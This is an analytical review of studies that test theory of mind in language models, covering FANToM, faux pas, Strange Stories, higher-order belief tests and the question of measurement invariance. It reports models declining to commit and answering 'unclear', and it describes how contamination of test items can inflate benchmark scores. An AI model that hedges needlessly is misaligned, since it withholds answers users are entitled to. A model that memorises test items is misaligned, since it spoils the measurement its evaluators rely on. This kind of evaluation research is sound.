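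Other results also suggest that FANToM doesn't require an exact program. In DWM, an earlier approach, language models represent the successive states of a story without PDDL's fixed rules. GPT-4o scored 71% on FANToM with DWM, but its score on MMToM-QA fell to 36%. *Social World Models* (2025) describes another kind of structured record, written by OpenAI's o3. These records raised the tested models' average FANToM score from 39% to 50%, the largest gain on any of five benchmarks.

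### The errors that remained

A model can have a correct record and still answer wrongly. Yi and colleagues read 40 of GPT-4o's remaining mistakes, 20 from MMToM-QA and 20 from MuMA-ToM. In 13 of them, the record was wrong or incomplete. In the other 27, about two thirds, the record was correct but the model reasoned badly from it.

One of the 13 is about David, who opens a kitchen cabinet. The model had classified the cabinet as a place instead of an object, an error that doesn't involve anyone's mental state. The program therefore treated the cabinet as something he couldn't open and left its contents out of what he had seen.

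Karen's story is one of the 27. She opens the fridge and closes it, then opens the microwave, which contains a bag of chips, and closes that too. Is she more likely to be looking for chips or for a remote control? The record correctly had her seeing the chips. GPT-4o even observed that she hadn't taken them and might want something else, but it still chose the chips. The keyed answer is the remote control, since someone who wants chips and finds them would normally take them. (It is an odd place to look for a remote control, so a reader may hesitate.)

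GPT-4o got about 12% of the questions on these two benchmarks wrong. Yi and colleagues estimate that bad reasoning caused about two-thirds of those errors, which is about 8% of all the questions. Because this estimate is based on only 40 mistakes, the share of errors due to reasoning could be anywhere from about 52% to 80%. The estimate may not apply to FANToM, where GPT-4o did worst, because Yi and colleagues inspected none of its errors there.

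A model with a correct record can also fail simply because it doesn't connect the question's wording with an event in that record. *Mind the Perspective* (2026), which tests another method on FANToM's belief questions, gives an example in which Victor leaves a conversation and later rejoins it. The question is who Victor believes "joined the conversation later", and the answer is Victor himself. The record contained his return, but the model didn't connect it with that phrase.

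### Is hearing part of the bookkeeping?

The strongest objection to Yi and colleagues' conclusion is that their record includes what each person has seen and heard. Many psychologists would count working that out as part of theory of mind, unlike keeping track of where the chips are or who is in the kitchen, which any reader of the story needs to do. Percepts and knowledge are two of the seven areas in the review by Beaudoin and colleagues, alongside beliefs.

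The overlap is greatest on FANToM. To answer "Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever?", the model only has to check which characters' lists of heard remarks mention the golden retriever. With the record, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 27% to 73% on information access questions and from 26% to 77% on answerability questions. If the overall average weights the three kinds of question equally, its accuracy on belief questions rose only from 83% to 86%. GPT-4o had made far fewer errors on belief questions to begin with, and the record helped most on the questions whose answers it nearly contained.

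Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 seem to have gained much more on belief questions, roughly 20 points each on the same assumption. The record probably removed a real obstacle to answering these questions, but the result doesn't show what the obstacle was. The models may have been unable to follow the conversation, or they may have followed it without working out what each person knew.

Giving models two different records of the conversation would separate these explanations. The first would list only who came and went and who said what, and the second would add what each person saw and heard. Any gain from the first record would measure the effect of keeping track of events, which is an auxiliary demand. Any further gain from the second would measure something closer to theory of mind. The existing ablations don't make this comparison because they remove the whole computed record.

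### From hearing to believing

Jung and colleagues tested perception inference (who heard what) separately from perception-to-belief inference (what each person therefore believes), as they had with ToMi. For FANToM, one of the researchers marked when each person joined and left the conversation, and a program then listed who heard each utterance.

The eight models were good at perception inference, averaging 92.6% when asked to list who heard each utterance. GPT-4o got 97.7% right in the false-belief conversations. Jung and colleagues then gave the models the correct lists and asked FANToM's original questions. They also tried removing every utterance the person in question hadn't heard. GPT-4o's all-correct scores are below. In the true-belief conversations, the others tell the returning person what they missed.

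| What GPT-4o received | False belief | True belief |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Conversation, told to think step by step | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| Conversation with correct lists of hearers | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Heard utterances only, from GPT-4o's own lists | 56.6% | 11.7% |
| Heard utterances only, from correct lists | 57.1% | 10.2% |

GPT-4o could produce nearly the same lists itself, and providing the correct lists didn't help at all, but removing the unheard utterances helped greatly. Jung and colleagues conclude that models struggle to infer beliefs from perceptions and lack inhibitory control, the ability to ignore information irrelevant to the task.

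The contrast between 97.7% and 0.6% exaggerates the difference in performance, because the first figure is accuracy per utterance and the second requires a whole set of answers to be right. If errors were independent, 97.7% accuracy per utterance would give a completely correct list for only 63% of 20-utterance conversations. The false-belief conversations have about 12 questions each, so an average accuracy of 65% could produce an all-correct score of 0.6%. The rise from 0.6% to 57.1% is better evidence, because both figures use the same scoring. With independent errors, it would correspond to a rise from about 65% to 95% per question.

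The jump is harder to interpret. Once a program has removed everything Gianna didn't hear, the model's input contains only the parts of the conversation she heard. The model can answer a question about her belief by reporting the remaining text, so the task no longer meets Quesque and Rossetti's non-merging condition. The 57.1% score shows that the questions are manageable when there is nothing to ignore, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o can infer what someone believes from what they perceived.

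The true-belief scores don't fit the inhibitory-control explanation. When a person has heard everything they need to know, the model has little to suppress, yet GPT-4o scored only 10.2% even with the right utterances selected. It may have been biased toward answering that people don't know things. In one prompt, the model must judge whether a person knows the "precise correct answer", and a model with this bias could answer no for someone who has heard only a retelling. GPT-5.5's mistake about Cash looks similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the opposite pattern when given the lists of hearers. It scored 50.5% on true belief and 0% on false belief, as if it treated everyone as knowing everything. A model's general tendency to answer that people know things seems to have a large effect on its FANToM scores, regardless of how well it tracks what each person believes.

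### Whether the two findings conflict

Yi and colleagues gave GPT-4o a record of what people saw and heard, and its accuracy on FANToM rose to about 79%. Jung and colleagues gave the same model a record of who heard what, and its score stayed near zero. The first result seems to suggest that the model has trouble tracking what each person perceived, while the second seems to suggest that it has trouble inferring beliefs even when it has that information.

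Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups ran and scored the tests. If errors were independent, a model that answered 78.5% of questions correctly would get all 12 questions in a set right only about 5% of the time. Yi and colleagues recognise that this all-correct scoring is stricter, but they don't report it for their method. They also let the model reason step by step before answering, while Jung and colleagues' example prompts ask for an answer without an explanation. This difference in prompting probably matters a lot, since step-by-step reasoning on its own raised GPT-4o's false-belief score from 1.7% to 24.1%.

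The records also have different layouts. Jung and colleagues' record lists who heard each utterance, so the model still has to pick out what Gianna heard and ignore the rest. Yi and colleagues' record has a list for each person, so some of that selection is already done, and the record is closer to the filtered conversation that helped in Jung and colleagues' experiment.

The findings are therefore compatible, but they count against the simplest version of Yi and colleagues' conclusion. GPT-4o could work out who heard what when asked, and a program that only deleted text could then raise its score from 1.7% to 56.6%. So the model had the information and could extract it, but failed to use it when the question was about what someone knew or believed. Keeping what Kailey heard apart from what everyone else heard, and answering from that, is most of what FANToM is meant to measure, so calling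 the failure "state tracking" misleadingly suggests that this is an auxiliary demand.

Testing Yi and colleagues' record with all-correct scoring, and Jung and colleagues' lists with step-by-step reasoning, would make the two results comparable. It would also show how much of GPT-4o's failure came from answering without reasoning first.

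## Human test batteries given to language models

Psychologists also have theory-of-mind tests for older children and adults, and several research groups have given these to language models. The tests cover hints, white lies and tactless remarks, which stories about moved objects leave out. They can also allow a better comparison with people. FANToM's human score comes from 11 students, whereas one of the studies below collected more than 29,000 answers from adults in Britain.

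Psychologists developed most of the tests in these batteries to detect difficulties in understanding other people, for example in autism or schizophrenia. A test that detects such difficulties well can still provide little information about a test taker that finds it easy or answers questions in an unusual way.

### Five tests in one study

Strachan and colleagues made the broadest comparison, in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. They gave five tests to OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and to LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta. About 50 adults took each test, and each model took each test 15 times in separate chats. Follow-up experiments brought the total number of people to 1,907.

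| Test | Example | What the test taker must say |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Someone leaves an object in a box, and someone else moves it to a cupboard | Where the first person will look |
| Irony | In pouring rain, a man says "Lovely weather" | Whether he believes it |
| Hinting | Beside a closed window, a friend says it's a bit hot | What she means and what she wants done |
| Strange stories | A girl who wanted a rabbit gets books and says she is happy with them | Why she says this |
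| Faux pas | A visitor insults her friend's new curtains | Whether the visitor knew they were new |

(The irony and hinting examples illustrate the format and are not actual test items.)

All the tests except irony were already public, so the researchers wrote new items for the other four to check for memorised answers. The only clear drop in scores was GPT-3.5's on faux pas, and it had hardly passed the original faux pas items. Strachan and colleagues acknowledge that this check is weaker for false belief and faux pas, because the items share a regular structure that could allow a shortcut.

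The next table shows how many percentage points each model scored above or below people on the original items. The paper labels these figures "Z", but some are 0.00 and still statistically significant, which is impossible for a Z statistic. They are probably estimates of the difference in typical scores.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | All near 100% | All near 100% | All near 100% |
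| Irony | 0 (significantly better) | −17 | −42 |
| Hinting | 0 (significantly better) | 0 | −20 |
| Strange stories | +13 | −6 (not significant) | −13 |
| Faux pas | −40 | −80 | +10 |

### A low score and a high score on faux pas

GPT-4 did at least as well as people on every test except faux pas, the only test on which LLaMA2 did better than people.

In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her best friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill is going to get some new ones. The test taker has to say whether anyone said something they shouldn't have, what it was, and whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and also has to answer a question that checks whether they followed the story. Psychologists normally give credit only if all four answers are right. Strachan and colleagues counted only the answer about what the speaker knew, which should be "no"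 in every story, because some people had refused to blame a speaker who had merely forgotten something.

If the figures in the table are differences in typical scores, people got about 90% of these questions right, GPT-4 about 50% and GPT-3.5 about 10%. LLaMA2 got 100% in 14 of its 15 runs.

The GPT models recognised that Jill would be hurt, and almost none of their wrong answers claimed that Lisa knew about the curtains. Only two of 349 responses said that the speaker knew. Nearly all the others said that the story didn't give enough information. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations:

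- The model can't infer what the speaker knew.
- It can think of the right explanation but can't choose between that and the alternatives.
- It recognises the right explanation as the likeliest but is too cautious to commit to it.

To find out which explanation was right, the researchers asked instead whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered every question correctly. GPT-3.5 failed on about 9% of items and needed a further prompt on about 3%. The researchers concluded that excessive caution had caused the low scores.

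The weakness of this experiment was that "didn't know" was still the correct answer every time, so the researchers wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one story, Michael was an awkward boy who wrote poetry at school, but has since become confident. At a reunion he meets Amanda, a former classmate. In the faux pas version, she tells him she hopes the awkward boy who wrote poetry isn't there. In the neutral version, she asks where the bar is. In the third, she asks whether he still writes poetry, which implies that she recognises him. Nine hundred people answered one item each, and each model answered every item 15 times.

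| | Faux pas | Neutral | Speaker seems to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| People unsure what the speaker knew | 4% | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-4 unsure | 7% | 47% | 19% |
| People who thought someone said something wrong | 84% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 15% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 71% | 88% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4's answers about what the speaker knew changed with the story in the same direction as people's. It was unsure much more often in the neutral version, where the text gives no reason to prefer either answer. LLaMA2 was never unsure, and it reported that someone had said something wrong even when Amanda had only asked about the bar. It answered "didn't know" more often in the faux pas version than in the neutral one, but its answers didn't differ reliably between the neutral version and the version in which Amanda seems to recognise Michael. Strachan and colleagues conclude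 that LLaMA2's success on the original test may have come from a bias towards assuming that people don't know things.

The original test could not have revealed any of this. Three imaginary test takers show why:

| Test taker | Stories in which the speaker doesn't know | Stories in which the speaker knows |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the story and commits to an answer | 100% | 100% |
| Follows the story but always answers "unclear" | 0% | 0% |
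| Ignores the story and always answers "didn't know" | 100% | 0% |

The usual faux pas question produces only the scores in the middle column, where the best reasoner and the one who ignores the story get the same score and the cautious reasoner looks completely incompetent. Psychologists could tolerate this when testing people if few adults answered by a fixed rule or refused to guess, but that isn't a safe assumption about a model. As with the Sally-Anne test, the remedy is to add a matched story with the opposite answer.

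### How far the follow-up experiments go

The evidence that GPT-4 could make the inference is fairly strong, but it's less clear that GPT-4 had already made it and was holding back. The reworded question mentions the possibility that Lisa didn't know, so the model doesn't have to generate it. Strachan and colleagues report that their results also held when they gave credit for answers that merely mentioned ignorance as a possibility. Apparently GPT-4 often didn't mention the right explanation until it appeared in the question. A model that reaches a conclusion and withholds it would get the same scores as one that reaches it only when prompted. The difference matters outside the test because a person asking for advice may not know which possibility to raise.

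Strachan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's efforts to stop its models from inventing facts also made them less likely to go beyond the text. This explanation for the caution is speculative, because the researchers had no access to the training process and couldn't test it.

The case against LLaMA2 is also weaker than the 100% figures make it appear. LLaMA2 did respond differently to tactless and neutral remarks, so it wasn't answering "didn't know" to everything. Where it showed no difference, the Bayes factor was 0.56, so the data favoured "no difference" by less than two to one. LLaMA2 was clearly biased towards finding fault with what people said, but it is less certain that it was biased towards attributing ignorance to them.

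A second faux pas study, *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026), reported a very different score for GPT-4: 92% in both English and German, compared with 95% for neurotypical adults. GPT-3.5 scored 84% in English and 80% in German. Differences in scoring may explain much of the contrast. Each story was worth six points, so a model that lost only one point per story, for the question about what the speaker knew, would still get 83%. Under Strachan and colleagues' rule, the same answers would get zero. The model versions and prompts may also have differed, so the two studies don't establish that GPT-4 improved.

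### Children as a comparison

*Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 models with 73 children at two schools in the Netherlands. Seven of the models had further training to follow instructions, and four were base models, trained only to continue text. The 37 children aged seven and eight took Sally-Anne tests and the Strange Stories. The 36 children aged nine and ten took the Imposing Memory test, which has longer stories and questions about nested mental states.

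In the second-order Sally-Anne story, an ice-cream van is by a fountain. Anne goes home for her purse, and the ice-cream man tells Sally that he is moving to the swings. He then meets Anne and tells her too, but Sally doesn't know this. Sally later hears that Anne has gone to buy ice cream, and the test-taker must say where Sally thinks Anne went. The correct answer is the fountain.

In one Imposing Memory story, Sam wants stamps for his grandmother's birthday card, and his classmate Helen sends him to the wrong place. The child has to say, for example, whether Helen thought Sam didn't believe she knew where the shop was. Memory questions, which combine a similar number of facts, serve as controls.

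For the Sally-Anne tests and the Strange Stories, a correct short answer earned one point. Two experts also agreed on a score from zero to two for the explanation the child or model gave. GPT-4 scored close to full marks on the Strange Stories and was the only model to do consistently well on Imposing Memory. No base model reached the children's overall average.

Van Duijn and colleagues wrote two kinds of new versions of the Sally-Anne tests and the Strange Stories, some that changed only names and objects and others with completely new stories. The larger instruction-trained models did equally well on all versions of the Strange Stories. But on a completely new second-order false-belief story, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored well below the children, so familiarity may have raised their scores on the original version.

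The claim that GPT-4 surpassed children is hard to interpret because the children did surprisingly badly. They averaged 0.45 out of 1 on the first-order Sally-Anne test, which most four-year-olds pass. A correct answer without an adequate reason earned only one point out of three, so every child could have known where Sally would look and the average would still be 0.45 if their reasons earned about a third of a point each. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that the children found it challenging to type answers into a text box. Typing is no obstacle for a language model, so this auxiliary demand, which affected only the children, probably explains part of the gap.

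### Nested beliefs and a majority of adults

In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street and colleagues compared models with adults on more deeply nested mental states. They wrote seven new stories in the style of the Imposing Memory test, about situations such as infidelity or rivalry at work. Each story has 20 true-or-false statements, ten about mental states and ten factual ones of matching complexity.

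Street and colleagues count the reader's own mind as the first order, so their "sixth order" is fifth-order in the terminology used here.

| Order here | Order in the paper | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Second | 3 | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| Third | 4 | 73% | 79% | 82% |
| Fourth | 5 | 82% | 77% | 98% |
| Fifth | 6 | 93% | 71% | 82% |

Overall, GPT-4 scored 89%, adults 90% and Google's Flan-PaLM 84%. On the factual statements, GPT-4 scored 94% and adults 97.5%, so both scored a few points lower on statements about mental states.

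The abstract reports that GPT-4 exceeded adults at the highest order, and *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* repeats this in its review of the field, but Street and colleagues' own test found no significant difference at that order. Each percentage comes from only 14 statements, which they presented in four formats, so the 11-point gap is about one and a half statements. The adults' lead one order lower was statistically significant, but it is little more than two statements, and the test counted the four formats as separate evidence.

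The small number of statements may also explain why scores fall and then rise again. A few third-order statements may have been unusually hard, although Street and colleagues found nothing odd about them. This explanation is simpler than their speculation that people switch to a new mental process for the more deeply nested statements.

The adult scores measure how often the majority was right, not how often a typical adult was. Street and colleagues collected 29,259 responses, one per person, or about 52 for each statement in each format, and counted the human answer as correct if the majority was correct. If each person had only a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, a majority of 52 people would still be right about 90% of the time. Real errors aren't independent in this way, but the average individual's accuracy could be well below the 90% in the table. GPT-4 matched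 the accuracy of the majority answer, which may be a higher standard than "adult human performance" suggests.

In a pilot with 1,440 people, participants did relatively poorly on 17 statements. The researchers attributed 15 of these problems to ambiguity and reworded 14 statements and one story. These changes make errors easier to interpret, and few of the benchmarks written by programs or language models have had a comparable check.

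### What changes when a model takes the test

Models normally read descriptions of what a child would see or hear. In the usual Sally-Anne test, the child watches Anne move the marble and has to notice that Sally has gone. In a written version, a sentence reports each event. Street and colleagues' stories also describe visual signals such as a raised eyebrow. In real life, someone has to notice the eyebrow among everything else going on in the room, whereas a reader can infer that it's probably important because the story mentions it. Using text gives adults and models the same words, so the task is equal in that sense, but it leaves out much of what makes theory of mind difficult in everyday life.

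Strachan and colleagues tested 50 people, which let them estimate how adults vary, while their 15 chats with GPT-4 showed how much one model varies between attempts. If the model always made the same mistake on one story, all 15 runs would contain that mistake. More runs would make the average more precise but wouldn't show how the model would do on different stories. Van Duijn and colleagues instead set their models to give almost the same answer each time.

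It also matters whether a model answers each question separately. Strachan and colleagues gave all of a test's items in one chat, and GPT-3.5 made more mistakes on early irony items than on later ones. It may have picked up what the test required from the earlier questions. Street and colleagues gave models each statement separately and showed each person only one, so neither the models nor the people could improve with practice.

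Small changes in wording can affect models more than people. Street and colleagues used both "true or false?" and "false or true?". PaLM, the version of Flan-PaLM without instruction training, answered "true" 73% of the time with the first wording and 47% with the second. The order made almost no difference to GPT-4 or to people. A model's performance can also depend on the task format. Davinci-003 had solved about 90% of Kosinski's original tasks by completing sentences, but it did poorly when van Duijn and colleagues asked it open questions about Sally and Anne.

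Street and colleagues avoided free answers altogether. They compared the probability a model gave to "true" with the probability it gave to "false", counting different capitalisations together:

*P*(true) = *p*(true) / (*p*(true) + *p*(false))

If the versions of "true" have a combined probability of 40% and the versions of "false" 20%, *P*(true) is 67%, and the model's answer counts as "true". The other 40%, which might include "unclear", is ignored. This removes the option that lost GPT-4 so many points on faux pas, so its high score here is compatible with its low score there. The two tests also treat a fixed answer differently. An older Google model, LaMDA, answered "true" for every statement and scored 50%, because half were false. A model that always answered "no" to the faux pas question would score 100%.

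Scores on free-response tests can also reflect abilities other than theory of mind. On the Strange Stories, Strachan and colleagues gave two points for a full explanation in terms of mental states and one for a partial explanation. Someone who understands that the girl in one story wants to spare her parents' feelings might type "to be nice" and lose a point, while a chatbot tends to write a complete explanation without being asked for more detail. GPT-4's 13-percentage-point lead is about two points out of 16, so thoroughness could account for some of it. Disagreement between graders probably can't account for much, because pairs of graders agreed on more than 95% of the answers overall and at least 88% in the worst case.

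Some studies take the human score from older research instead of testing people themselves. *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* describes a study in which six models averaged 81% on five tests of emotional intelligence. The human average of 56% came from the studies that validated those tests. The people in those studies may have had different instructions and less reason to try hard, so the 25-point gap is less informative than it would be if one study had tested both groups in the same way.

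### Ceiling effects and newer models

Tests made to detect impairment are prone to ceiling effects, in which scores bunch near the maximum, as they do on BigToM. Suppose a clinic uses ten short stories to identify patients who have trouble with hints. Most patients get about five right and most other adults get nine or ten, so the test serves its purpose. Now suppose two chatbots take it, one that understands 99% of such hints and one that understands 96%. The second makes four times as many mistakes, but it will still get all ten stories right 66% of the time, compared with 90% for the first. On most occasions both will get full marks, and when their scores differ, the gap will usually be a single story.

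Even a model that gets 12 out of 12 strange stories right might fail on as many as 22% of similar stories, at the usual 95% confidence level. Giving the model the same 12 stories again wouldn't narrow this range.

Strachan and colleagues' results show how a ceiling effect can make a small advantage sound large. GPT-4 did "significantly better" than people on irony and hinting, although the estimated difference was zero. This is probably because most people already had full or nearly full marks and GPT-4 made fewer occasional slips. That is a real difference in reliability, but it is not evidence that GPT-4 understands subtler irony than people do, since the test has no items hard enough to show that. Strachan and colleagues did not run a statistical comparison for false belief because the scores hardly varied.

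Making the items harder helps only if people who understand the situation agree on the answer. When Strachan and colleagues gave 757 people altered false-belief stories like Ullman's, people failed on half of the alterations too.

Newer models have reached the ceiling on van Duijn and colleagues' tests. De Haan and colleagues reran them on GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. Every model got full marks on both Sally-Anne tests except Grok-3-mini, which scored 0.67 on the second-order one. Scores on the Strange Stories were nearly perfect. One of the few mistakes was about a father who enters a flour-covered kitchen and remarks how clean everything is. Claude and Grok-3-mini considered sarcasm but answered that he hadn't seen the mess. When scores are this high, one debatable story can determine which model scores highest.

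Scores varied slightly more on the Imposing Memory test. Claude answered every question correctly with reasoning on and 92% with it off. The models' errors on mental-state questions were all at one level of nesting, where DeepSeek R1 scored 0.5, though it got full marks on the deeper questions. De Haan and colleagues found that these errors fell on the same questions, which suggests that those questions were hard or badly worded, rather than a limit on how much nesting the models can handle.

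There seems to be no published rerun of Strachan and colleagues' full battery, or of Street and colleagues' statements, on models of this generation. Some recent papers report tests of older models. Street and colleagues' article appeared in a journal in January 2026, but they had collected GPT-4's answers two years earlier, and the 2026 faux pas study tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Street and colleagues withheld their stories from the 2024 preprint to keep them out of training data, but the journal version includes them in its supplementary material, so a future rerun may test models that were trained on them.

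## Whether the assumptions behind human tests hold for language models

LLaMA2 outscored people on the faux pas test but also found fault with harmless remarks, so its score didn't mean what the same score would mean for an adult. Psychologists can usually interpret a person's score because they assume that test takers work out their answers in roughly the same way, haven't studied the items, have familiar limits of language and memory, and behave consistently from one question to the next. Each of these assumptions is doubtful for a language model.

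### What a human test takes for granted

When two adults say that Sally will look in the basket, they probably reached that answer in similar ways. We can't entirely assume this even of children. Developmental psychologists have found that four- and five-year-olds who pass false-belief stories systematically get the true-belief versions wrong. Some of these children may be thinking "she can't see it, so she'll get it wrong". With only two places to choose from, a child who thinks this will answer the false-belief story correctly without any idea of what Sally believes.

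A language model can answer a false-belief question correctly without tracking what the character believes. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman imagine a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually in kitchens. Swapping the two rooms would expose this, since a model relying on where forks are usually kept would still answer "the kitchen" when Anne had left hers in the bedroom.

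Contamination breaks the assumption that the items are new, and Hu and colleagues describe a form of it that writing new items can't prevent. A company can keep updating a commercial model, and may train it on questions that researchers have sent. Suppose a model fails an altered story in March, and its developers then train it on that story. In May the updated model, which has the same name, passes, but it has no better method for solving such stories. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" and recommend testing open models, which stay fixed.

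A test-taker's limits in language and memory determine which control questions a test needs. A three-year-old may forget where the marble started, so the experimenter asks where it was. Few experimenters would ask an adult whether a person can see into a transparent bag, but GPT-4 had trouble with that inference. A model can therefore pass every control question written for children and still have a difficulty that nobody has checked for.

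Written stories also make whatever they mention seem important, as with the raised eyebrow, and this can mislead a reader as well as help. If a story mentions that Sam can't smell the popcorn, a reader may expect her to rely on the label. Hu and colleagues point to one of Shapira and colleagues' altered stories, in which the narrator remarks that a hard drive of audio files is "confusingly" labelled "video files". This hints that someone will be misled, but the correct answer depends on a character who hears the truth from her boss.

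A psychologist can learn something from ten short stories because people are consistent, and a person who understands one story will usually understand the next. The clearest evidence that models differ from people in this respect comes from questionnaires. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 human psychological instruments. These instruments often include opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agreed more with one kind agreed less with the other, with correlations from −.69 to −.82. For models, the correlations ranged from +.61 to +.81, so a model that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too. Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's.

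Such questionnaires have no right answers, so the figures don't apply directly to theory-of-mind tests. But a habit of giving one answer distorts those tests too, as PaLM's preference for "true" did. Models' actions can also be inconsistent with their predictions. Wang and colleagues cite work by Riemer and colleagues in which strong models could predict what others would do but struggled to adapt their own behavior accordingly.

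### Measurement invariance

Psychologists express much of this worry as a single requirement, measurement invariance: the probability of an answer depends on the test taker's ability and not on the group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a formal definition from Meredith (1993):

*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*)

Here *X* stands for the answers, *ξ* for the ability, *y* for a particular level of it and *g* for the group, while *F* is the distribution of the answers. For an item that is simply right or wrong, the requirement becomes

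*P*(correct | ability, group) = *P*(correct | ability)

A model and a child with the same ability must have the same chance of getting the item right. Sühr and colleagues also use a simple equation for the score on one item, *i*:

*X*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ*ξ* + *ε*ᵢ

The term *α* is the expected score of someone with no ability, *λ* is how much the score rises with ability, and *ε* is random error. If *α* or *λ* differs between groups, the same score can reflect different abilities.

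An example with invented numbers shows how. Let ability be the share of false-belief stories that a test taker can solve by working out what the character believes. On the remaining stories, the child guesses between two places and is right half the time. The model falls back on familiar plots, which give the right answer 80% of the time. Their expected scores are

child: *ξ* + 0.5(1 − *ξ*) = 0.5 + 0.5*ξ*

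model: *ξ* + 0.8(1 − *ξ*) = 0.8 + 0.2*ξ*

| Stories solved by reasoning (invented) | Child's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 80% | 90% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A child who can solve 80% of the stories and guesses between two answers on the rest would score 90% on average. A model that can solve only 50% would also score 90% if it answered the rest by following a familiar plot that is right 80% of the time. With no ability at all, a model would score 80% this way, while a child who can solve half of the stories would score 75%. If researchers switched to stories in which the familiar plot is no better than a guess, the first child would still score 90%, but the model that can solve half would fall to 75%.

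Psychologists cannot observe *ξ* directly, so they estimate *α* and *λ* separately for each group from how answers to different items vary together, then test whether the estimates differ. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that researchers examine this thoroughly when they transfer a test from one human group to another.

This check is still needed when a model's average scores resemble people's. Sühr and colleagues note that on one personality test scored from 1 to 5, people's average trait scores range from 2.89 to 3.66. A program that gives the same answer to every statement can also score near the middle, because some statements are scored in reverse.

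The check is difficult to run on models because it's unclear what would count as a sample of test takers. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from the same few originals. Invariance may also fail between models, because one trained on stories about moved objects has an advantage over another of equal ability.

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI systems and develop tests specifically for them. Their argument is strong against claims such as "GPT-4 has the theory of mind of a six-year-old", which assume that a score means the same thing for a model as for a child. It is weaker against more limited uses. For example, a researcher can use a Sally-Anne story and its control to find out whether a model's answer changes when Sally sees the object being moved, without comparing the model with a child.

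Strict invariance may also be too demanding. *GYROval* notes that some cross-cultural researchers reject the requirement, and that an established index of human values fails it across countries. A weaker version requires only that *λ* be the same for both groups, and allows one group to score higher by a constant amount at the same ability. The invented example fails even this weaker version, because ability adds much less to the model's score than to the child's.

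### How well the tests work in people

If theory-of-mind tests measure their construct poorly in people, there is less validity to transfer to models in the first place.

Bloom and German describe another task, besides the false-photograph task, that young children fail even though it involves no beliefs. In this "screens" task, the child sees a marble go into a box, and a screen then hides the box. The experimenter puts a second box and a basket in front of the screen, places another marble in the second box, and moves that marble to the basket. Three-year-olds can't correctly say where the hidden marble is.

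Bloom and German also argued that much of theory of mind doesn't require reasoning about false beliefs. Before they turn two, children can imitate what an adult was trying to do, not just what the adult did, and can use a speaker's gaze to work out what a new word refers to. A low score on Sally-Anne therefore doesn't prove that a test taker lacks theory of mind, and a perfect score is evidence of only a small part of it.

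Some psychologists took the fact that autistic children often fail the false-belief task as evidence that it was valid, since difficulty with social communication is part of the definition of autism. Bloom and German replied that typical three-year-olds also fail it, although they communicate and pretend far better than the older autistic children who fail.

Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim*, dispute the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind. Several later studies found no significant difference between autistic and other children on first-order false-belief tasks. On the Strange Stories test, the original studies found a gap of about 1.7 standard deviations between autistic and other participants, but more than a dozen replications found an average gap of 0.23.

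Theory-of-mind tests depend heavily on language. In one study, vocabulary predicted nearly three quarters of the variation in false-belief scores, and in another it accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in scores on the Strange Stories. This is a particular problem when testing language models. If much of the difference between people's scores reflects their command of language, a model could do well because it writes fluently.

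The tests' convergent validity is also doubtful. The first correlation in the table below is Gernsbacher and Yergeau's average over 27 samples. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* cites the second in support of using the Eyes Test. The third and fourth come from *Predictive context biases binocular rivalry in children and adults*. Perner, Lang and Kloo report the last, from 56 children aged three to six, in *Theory of Mind and Self-Control*. The right-hand column gives the square of each correlation.

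| Measures compared | Correlation | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the Mind in the Eyes and Strange Stories | .09 | 1% |
| Reading the Mind in the Eyes and the Short Story Task | .49 | 24% |
| Reading the Mind in the Eyes and stories about mental states | .42 | 18% |
| Reading the Mind in the Eyes and stories about physical events | .35 | 12% |
| False belief and a card-sorting task | .65 | 42% |

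The first correlation should be substantial, but it is only .09. Unreliable tests can weaken a correlation, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. Even if both tests had a reliability of only 0.6, correcting for it would raise the correlation to just .15.

The Eyes Test correlates more strongly with the other two sets of stories about mental states. But it correlates almost as strongly with stories about physical events, which counts against its discriminant validity. The correlations in the third and fourth rows come from a mixed group of children and adults, so both may partly reflect age.

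Children's performance on the Sally-Anne test correlates most strongly with their performance on sorting cards by a changing rule, which tests self-control and flexible attention. This is possibly because Sally-Anne also requires self-control, since the child has to resist naming the marble's real location. But the correlation was equally strong when children had to explain a character's mistaken action instead of predicting it, which supposedly needs less self-control. Perner and colleagues therefore looked for a deeper connection between the two abilities. Both abilities also improve with age in young children, which could inflate the correlation.

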